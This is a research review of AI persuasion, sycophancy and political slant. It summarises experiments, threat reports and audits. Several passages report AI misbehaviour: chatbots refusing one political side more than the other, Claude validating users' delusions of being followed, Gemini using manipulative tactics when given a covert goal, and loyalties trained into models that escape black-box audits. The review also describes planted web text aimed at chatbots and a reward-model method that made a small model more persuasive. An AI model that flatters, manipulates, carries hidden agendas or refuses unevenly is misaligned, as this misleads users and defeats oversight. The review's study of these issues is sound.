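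Critics reply that OpenAI assessed its models for persuasion until April 2025 despite the difficulty. They add that cheaper proxies may exist. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, and software can count claims. Such a proxy would need checking against people now and then, but not before every release.

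The researcher was also talking about malicious persuasion. Flattery and slant are easier to test because they appear in the model's own answers. Yao and colleagues measured deference to users without recruiting any. Such a test can show that a disposition exists, but not how much harm it does.

Two of the critics Goldman and Kahn quoted had broader complaints. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people who know little about AI. A test that reports the average effect on adults would not show this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models seemed to be "inching up" on them.

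### How persuasive models are when someone tells them to persuade

The remaining argument for putting misuse first is that capable models make deliberate persuasion cheap. Instead of relying on posts, a campaigner can now have a model argue with each voter individually, and experiments suggest this works much better.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

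The content of a model's messages affected opinion more than personalization did. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than one point. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

People with modest resources can also build persuasive AI. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

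Defenders can fairly call this alarming, but it is also awkward for them, because someone who runs an open model on his own computer has no account for a company to ban. The experiment did still depend on a company, since the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. Critics can also point to the developers' own training. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attributed the gain to post-training, which misuse safeguards do not cover.

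The 2026 study asked whether models could beat people who are good at persuasion. In its first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the top tenth or so from a four-round persuasion tournament, fundraising canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI side used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Opinion shifts are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unpolitical:

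| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

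The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A machine can supply that volume cheaply, whereas the canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, and each could talk to only one person at a time.

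A fourth experiment tested whether the advantage extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

These gains mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations, the researchers surveyed the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on new donations. The 2025 study had found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. This fading supports the defenders' claim that damage to beliefs can heal, but weakens their claim that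 deliberate persuasion is an urgent threat, except just before a vote. It is little guide to the effects of a chatbot that somebody consults every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

### How far detected operations have reached

Both studies paid people to sit through a political conversation, but an influence operation has to find its own audience. The companies' threat reports suggest that most operations struggle to find one.

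Investigators usually rate the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Content in Category One stays within a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic described nine operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rated eight of them, placing one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake commenters promoted them, but Anthropic found little sign that real people paid attention.

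The exceptions already had an audience before they used AI. The Category Four case was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose content aired daily on an FM radio station. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material.

OpenAI's findings are similar. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank with a website full of copied academic articles and an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. Typical posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000–20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI put a cluster of accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, with no evidence of breakout. According to PC Gamer, it gave the same rating to a Chinese operation that spread cartoons and rumours to stir up hostility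 to American data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records that the operators had even asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms. They had enough content and labour but still lacked readers.

Defenders can rightly answer part of this by pointing out that the reports cover only operations that somebody caught. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, so low reach is partly a sign that misuse safeguards work. Anthropic also loses sight of an operation once it goes live and has to rely on outside research. Few of these operators used the format that did so well in the experiments. One that did, linked to an Iranian opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. If more operations work like that, today's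 ratings may be a poor guide.

Critics argue instead that if propagandists lack an audience, the party with the greatest influence may be the one whose audience comes to it. Suppose an influence operation reaches 2,000 people and moves each by 10 points, while a slanted chatbot moves 50 million people by a tenth of a point. The chatbot's total effect is 250 times as large. These numbers are invented, but Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point about mass persuasion: exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does and can therefore matter more. The comparison assumes that a slanted chatbot moves people even when nobody has told it to persuade them, whereas the persuading models in both studies were instructed to persuade.

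## The view that misuse and model dispositions cannot be separated

Critics and defenders of misuse safeguards both sort harms by whether somebody intended them. People who take the third position think this often fails, because a disposition can serve somebody's bad intent and a safeguard against misuse can itself be a disposition that misleads people. They cite refusals, developers and operators with agendas, text that outsiders plant for models to absorb, and users who prompt flattery by saying what they think or who they are.

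### Uneven refusals

Developers train a model to refuse, so a rule about refusing political requests becomes a political disposition of the model, whatever the rule's purpose. If the model refuses one side's requests more often than the other's, the safeguard has created slant.

Restrictions on election questions seem to have done this. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models for percentages on the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused to give figures for Kamala Harris, often saying that it avoided "influencing political outcomes", but did not refuse for Donald Trump. The researchers suspect a guardrail against misleading election predictions, though the wording of the prompts may also have contributed.

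Restrictions also vary by election. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot refused 20% of prompts about the European Parliament election and none about the US presidential election. Restrictions can vary by language too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

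Timoneda's own experiment tested whether refusals depend on who is asking. In each conversation, a scripted user chatted with one of six AI systems and revealed a randomly assigned political view, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Across 7,500 conversations on five topics, two AI judges recorded whether the system gave its own view and which way it leaned. An answer that set out both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

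On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, while the other five systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives more often than liberals. Claude Opus 4.8 did the opposite, giving a view in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else, although some of the views it gave conservatives were liberal. All six systems went along with the user's taste when the topic was pineapple on pizza, so they can adapt to a user, and their restraint on abortion reflects choices that developers made.

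An ordinary bias test can miss all of this. Suppose a test scores answers from 0 to 10 and counts each refusal as a neutral 5. A system that refuses everyone averages 5, and so does one whose answers score 9 for liberals and 1 for conservatives, if equal numbers of each ask. DeepSeek looked moderate on abortion when Timoneda scored its refusals at 5, but the few answers it gave strong conservatives averaged about 0.1, which corresponds to banning abortion in nearly all cases.

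Timoneda counts a balanced answer as a refusal, though many users would be content with one, so his rates sound harsher than they are. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) counts only cases in which a model declines to help. On its own test, it reports rates of 1% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Grok 4.3, and training cut another model's rate from 4% to zero. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggests encouraging models to decline certain political prompts to limit bias. Timoneda's results suggest that a developer that follows this advice should also check who gets the refusals.

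### Operators and developers with an agenda

A developer can catch the motorists' lobby by reading its system prompt. This check does not help when the operator and the developer are the same company, as with xAI's Grok. In July 2025, Grok began answering a question differently the day after Elon Musk complained about its reply.

Some operators are open about their politics. The conservative social network Gab designed its chatbot, Arya, to be conservative, so users can allow for its slant. When Brookings asked Arya to rate the American parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. The slant of Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social, is harder to detect. It runs on the search company Perplexity's technology, and its answers to political quizzes came out left of centre, but it cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. Someone who judged it by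 its quiz answers would miss the slant in its sources.

A developer could also hide an agenda. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside testers rarely exposed a loyalty trained into a model, even when they knew whom it served, but that screening the training data worked better. Usually only people inside the company can do that screening, and they may be the ones with the agenda.

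In China the government sets the agenda for AI developers. Rules it issued in 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could sway public opinion. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% of the time (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some replies were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

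Training data might explain part of the gap, since decades of censorship have removed much of the relevant text from the Chinese web. It probably doesn't explain all of it. Questions in English should draw less on censored text, but Pan and Xu found that switching language changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM refused least, which could be because it came out before the rules took effect or because it has academic origins. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu say that it does not prove the rules caused the refusals.

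The Chinese case makes it hard to separate misuse safeguards from slant, because the same software can do both. Pan and Xu quote a regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign in which companies improved their accuracy at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes censorship from safety refusals by the motive behind them, but a user who reads "I can't help with that" cannot see the motive.

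No misuse safeguard applies to the developer itself, which writes the usage policy and decides what the classifiers look for. If a developer trains an agenda into its model, staff who don't share that agenda might find it in the training data. Outsiders can ask many companies' models the same questions and compare the answers, as Pan and Xu did. Chinese regulators audit developers, but they check that the models handle political questions the way the state wants.

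### Planted text and state media

Outsiders can influence a company's models without access to the company by adding to the text its models use. In March 2025 the misinformation tracker NewsGuard claimed that Pravda, a Russian network, was doing this on a large scale. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The network has about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

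The Decoder noted that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which raises the question of whom the network is for. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a practice it calls LLM grooming. However, its researchers wrote only of "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

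NewsGuard's figure comes from questions about 15 false stories that the network had spread, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users run into them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own small audit and found little evidence of grooming. They attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have published little about. Both explanations can be true, because propagandists can fill a void on purpose, but the remedies differ. If the network is grooming chatbots, companies should block it. If the problem is data voids, another network can fill the gap after the first is blocked, so chatbots need to tell users when they find nothing reliable.

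Evidence is stronger for state media that governments wrote for human readers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, contained text matching news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked official sites would still keep most of the matching text.

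Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra pretraining on the scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers across languages. On a companion website, they report that human annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the national language favoured the government more where the media were less free, and Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The international result is a correlation, and other differences between countries could contribute to it.

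Chatbots' citations lean the same way. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) finds that AI systems answering in a country's own language cite its state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 61% of the predicted number. One possible reason is that commercial publishers increasingly restrict access to their work while governments give theirs away.

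A developer that trains a model not to flatter users may still leave it too trusting of outside sources. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note saying that a verified source gave a different, wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. In three open models, the researchers could suppress most of this deference to sources while leaving much of the agreement with users in place. They could also do the reverse. The experiment put the note directly in the prompt, so it does not measure how often a real search would turn up a planted page.

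### Opinions and identities that draw out flattery

Users can unintentionally change the political opinions a model gives. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of users' stated opinions from the effect of their political identity. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 450 US policy dilemmas, each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality standards increase both investment in renewable energy and compliance costs for factories. The researchers then asked 13 models, most of them open, for an opinion on each item. Each model saw the item alone, with a description of the user's political group, with an opinion in the user's own voice, or with both.

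Three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). For each model, Fu and colleagues measured the gap between how far right-leaning users shifted its answers and how far left-leaning users did. A gap of zero would mean the user made no difference.

| Model | Gap from political group alone | Gap from stated opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
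| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that shifted most in response to a user's group tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi K2.5 even shifted away from stated opinions, so a test that used only opinions would have rated it resistant to flattery. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives voiced a left-leaning opinion, Kimi still shifted 6.9 points to the right.

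The judges also flagged answers that gave one side's facts and omitted the other's, which is what misled the undecided voter. They flagged 9% of answers when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it was given the user's political group and 28% when it was given the user's opinion. Operators can add a slant of their own. In five of the models, a political persona in the system prompt changed the model's position but hardly changed how far a user could then shift it. A single answer can therefore contain both an operator's agenda and flattery of the user.

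These numbers come from single replies about American politics, and the AI judges' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.63). Researchers disagree about which users get more flattery. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models changed their answers about eight times as much for a self-described conservative as for a progressive. It suggests that models already answer as though a progressive were asking, so part of the left-wing slant in earlier tests may be flattery of the presumed tester. Timoneda, however, found that most systems accommodated liberals more readily on abortion.

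If a model slants its answers toward the user's apparent views, a campaigner could pose as a motorist to get one-sided arguments. But a user who mentions her politics in passing intends no harm, and her request would not trigger a misuse safeguard.

### Whose intent it is, and who could notice

The cases can be set out by who, if anybody, intends the harm:

| Whose intent | Example | Safeguard that could notice | When it fails |
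|---|---|---|---|
| User | The campaigner's forty invented residents | Refusals, classifiers, account investigations | He runs an open model on his own computer |
| Operator | The lobby's secret system prompt | The developer's review of system prompts | The operator is also the developer |
| Developer | A hidden loyalty, or censorship that a state requires | No misuse safeguard, though staff checks on training data or outside tests might | Staff share the agenda, or testers don't know what to look for |
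| Outsider | Websites that somebody writes for chatbots to read | Filters on training data and search results, or account investigations if the outsider wrote the text with the company's chatbot | Other sites copy the text |
| Nobody | The voter's lopsided answer | No misuse safeguard, only tests that compare many answers | The tests average away differences between users |

The critics claim that ordinary use contains no sign of misuse. The lobby's system prompt was already an exception. The outsider's planted text is a partial one, because a company can sometimes spot it before its model trains on it, but by the time the voter asks her question the sign is gone.

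The developer's row doesn't support the critics' opponents, because someone intends harm there and misuse safeguards still can't detect it. These cases therefore narrow the critics' argument, but it still holds in both the developer's row and the row where nobody intends harm.

Much of the slant that researchers have measured still seems to belong in that last row. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 people and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while Grok's do not. The slant was avoidable, since on all 20 issues some answers won high approval from both sides. Brookings attributes the leaning of mainstream chatbots partly to training text from Reddit and Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional.

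Real cases are harder to sort into rows than the table suggests. When DeepSeek answers evasively about Chinese politics, the cause might be the government's rules or the censored text it learned from. Timoneda points out that companies disclose only part of how they shape political answers, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given behaviour. The third position is right about this, and this difficulty gives critics another reason to want tests of a model's answers, since those tests don't require knowing the motive.

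The motive still affects which remedy works. A developer can ban a lobby that misuses its model, but only retraining can lastingly remove a slant that came from raters' tastes. The motive can also change while the text stays the same. Waight and colleagues warn that governments now have a reason to write for models deliberately, but 6,400 documents would shift a model just as far if their writers did not know chatbots existed.

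## How much flattery and slant change what ordinary users believe

If the voter reads four paragraphs against the congestion charge and does not change her mind, the slant has done her little harm. Critics therefore need evidence that flattery and slant change what people believe when nobody has told the model to persuade, and that they affect enough people to matter compared with deliberate propaganda. The evidence is better for flattery, because researchers have tested it at roughly the strength found in commercial chatbots, whereas in experiments on slant they have nearly always told the model which way to lean.

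### How often models side with the user

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model agrees with a false statement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting her.

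Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open ones, on three sets of material. The first was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the writer of every post in the set. The third was 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Another AI model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

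On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 points higher. The models sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful conduct. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The figures 48, 51 and 47 average to about 49, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the baseline there is zero.

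The endorsement rate also leaves out many replies, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that explicitly endorsed the action or explicitly didn't. For the harmful statements, that left a median of 1,432 replies per model out of 6,560, or about 22%. The models endorsed 47% of those, which is roughly one in ten of all replies and gives a very different impression from "nearly half." Cheng and colleagues consider their measure conservative, because a chatbot that simply helps with a bad plan also signals approval, and they report similar findings when they count implicit approval.

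### What a flattering answer does to people

The *Science* study also includes three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel adapted from Reddit. They read a reply that either supported them or said they were wrong, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

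| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, flattered minus corrected | Willingness to repair, flattered minus corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, replies credited to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about the participant's own quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Flattery had a smaller effect in the more realistic setting. It made people about 28% less willing to repair an imagined quarrel in the first experiment, but only 10% less willing to repair a real one. People know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, so one conversation may be less likely to change their minds. The live chat was also limited to ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare participants distress, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title.

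In their messages to the other person, 75% of people who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had heard flattery. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a score out of seven.

The experiments had no neutral group, so they only compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that disapproves. The disapproving chatbot may have caused some of the difference. If the two moved people equally far in opposite directions, flattery would have reduced their willingness to repair a real quarrel by only about a quarter of a point. Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to leave out neutral replies, because readers often took them as approval. A chatbot that avoids judging anyone may therefore flatter its users too.

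This is still the closest anyone has come to measuring how the flattery in ordinary chatbots affects ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues modified the chatbot in the live experiment to make it flattering, but they checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. A friendlier tone made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot influenced participants. Telling them that the advice came from an AI instead of a person didn't either, although they trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice lower.

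Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher and saying they were more likely to return for similar advice. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This partly answers the complaint by Batzner and colleagues that researchers were measuring sycophancy without asking how people perceive it. Many people apparently see it as honesty, and those who saw the adviser as objective shifted their views more.

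### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Experiments show what flattery can do, but not how often it happens to people who bring their own problems to a chatbot. Anthropic has the data to study that. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one to rate the rest for their potential to distort beliefs, on a four-level scale. The screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so those that remained are the kind a misuse safeguard is designed to allow. Giving biased information or validating a questionable belief counts as moderate, while confirming a delusion or inventing facts counts as severe. The voter's answer, in which every statement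 was true, would rate as moderate at most.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to say that she regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. To give a sense of scale, they multiplied their rates by 100 million conversations a day, their conservative guess for a large chatbot. The last column does the same calculation for the other rows.

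| What the raters looked for | Share of conversations | About one in | At 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 | 18,000 |

Claude distorted beliefs most often through sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright fabrication. Some users said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Some people then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most users who adopted such beliefs expressed no regret, and users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others.

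Neither the small percentages that defenders can cite nor the large totals that critics can cite measure the effect of flattery, because the analysis has no comparison group. Users usually asked for validation and then built on it, and some would have found it elsewhere. Others may have been harmed without saying so in the chat, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues treat their counts of actual harm as a lower bound. The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale a one-level error can confuse moderate with severe.

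The average also combines subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all traffic. A company could therefore halve its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without changing how its model answers questions about relationships.

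Potentially distorting conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or different users began sending feedback.

### Slanted models and political decisions

In the leading experiment on political slant, participants had a conversation much like the voter's. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Nobody told them that the chatbot might be biased. Participants asked about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Most began with a question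 like "What is covenant marriage?", and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

Fisher and colleagues compared changes of opinion among users of the biased versions with changes among users of the neutral one. The biased versions shifted opinions significantly in five of the eight comparisons. On subjects that liberals usually support, the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high for Democrats who used the conservative version as for those who used the neutral one (the log-odds coefficient was 1.44, and e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). The figure for Republicans was almost the same.

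In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing public money between four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved about 8.5% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved about 8.4% the other way. Fisher and colleagues measured these changes from participants' own first plans and didn't subtract any change the neutral version produced. But in most comparisons, the effects of the slanted versions also differed significantly from those of the neutral one. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected, though those who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less.

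These are big effects for a short conversation, but the slant was strong because Fisher and colleagues had written it into the model's instructions, including what position to take on particular subjects. In this report's terms, that is agenda-driven influence, like the motorists' lobby with its secret system prompt. The study shows that a slanted conversation can change political choices, but not how much a chatbot's default slant changes them.

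On subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved both Republicans and Democrats in the liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. This may reflect a default slant in the model, since nobody had instructed the neutral version to take a side. But participants were learning about unfamiliar subjects, and accurate information might have moved them the same way. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no group that read balanced material instead of talking to a chatbot.

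User ratings measure the slant that models show by default. In a 2025 study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions, and respondents from both parties tended to see a lean to the left. Stray, who collected ratings with a different method, also found that most default answers lean liberal. Both studies show that people notice the slant when asked to look for it, but not that it changes anyone's mind. Readers may also find it easier to discount a slant they can see than a less visible one created by what an answer leaves out.

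In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of real use that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. At 100 million answers a day, that is fewer than 10,000. This estimate and the raters' finding could both be true, because OpenAI counted all answers, including recipes and computer code, whereas the raters saw only political ones. If one answer in a hundred is about politics, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI was also grading its own product, and the estimate can include only bias that its grader recognises.

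### Writing assistants that lean

People also use models to write, and a slanted model suggests slanted text for them to use. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and shifted their answers to a later attitude survey.

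A more recent experiment, *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggests how this happens. It examined 1,290 writing sessions on the same subject. An assistant set to be positive kept suggesting topics such as global connectivity and access to news, while one set to be critical kept suggesting addiction, bullying and loneliness. The topics in people's finished texts shifted as well. Both assistants suggested writing about friends and family, so a model can also slant a topic that both sides share. Writers who accept such suggestions may feel they are choosing their own arguments, though the assistant has narrowed the options. The undecided voter's options were narrowed in a similar way when her chatbot kept returning to costs.

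AI writing tools may mislead readers too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a systematic change, caused by a writer's use of AI, in how readers perceive the writer and their opinions. If the voter asks a chatbot to tidy her letter to the council and the result sounds angrier than she is, the council may misjudge public feeling even though her own view hasn't changed. Tests that measure only users' opinions will not detect this.

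Researchers set up both the opinionated assistants and Fisher and colleagues' chatbots to be slanted, so these studies don't show how far a commercial writing tool without such a setting would shift its users' beliefs.

### A model with a covert goal

Google DeepMind has come closer to separating manipulation that a model is told to carry out from the model's own habits. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for at least five turns, and rated it again. They then faced choices that seemed real, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about £3 to support a campaign group. The group was fictitious,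 as participants learned at the end.

They divided participants into three groups:

- In the told-to-manipulate group, the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.
- In the covert-goal group, the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
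- In the flip-card group, participants read cards with arguments and didn't talk to a model. The cards also favoured one side.

Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies in the told-to-manipulate group and in 8.8% in the covert-goal group, where the instructions gave Gemini a goal but didn't ask for these tactics.

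The extra tactics added little persuasion. On policy questions, both chatbots changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, and Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two chatbots. In finance, both chatbots also beat the cards, and the manipulative one did better than the other only at strengthening views that people already held. In health, the covert-goal chatbot strengthened existing views less often than the cards did, and only the manipulative one was better than the cards at reversing them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it repetitive and less engaging, and that participants may have found the cards persuasive because they looked like focus-group reviews.

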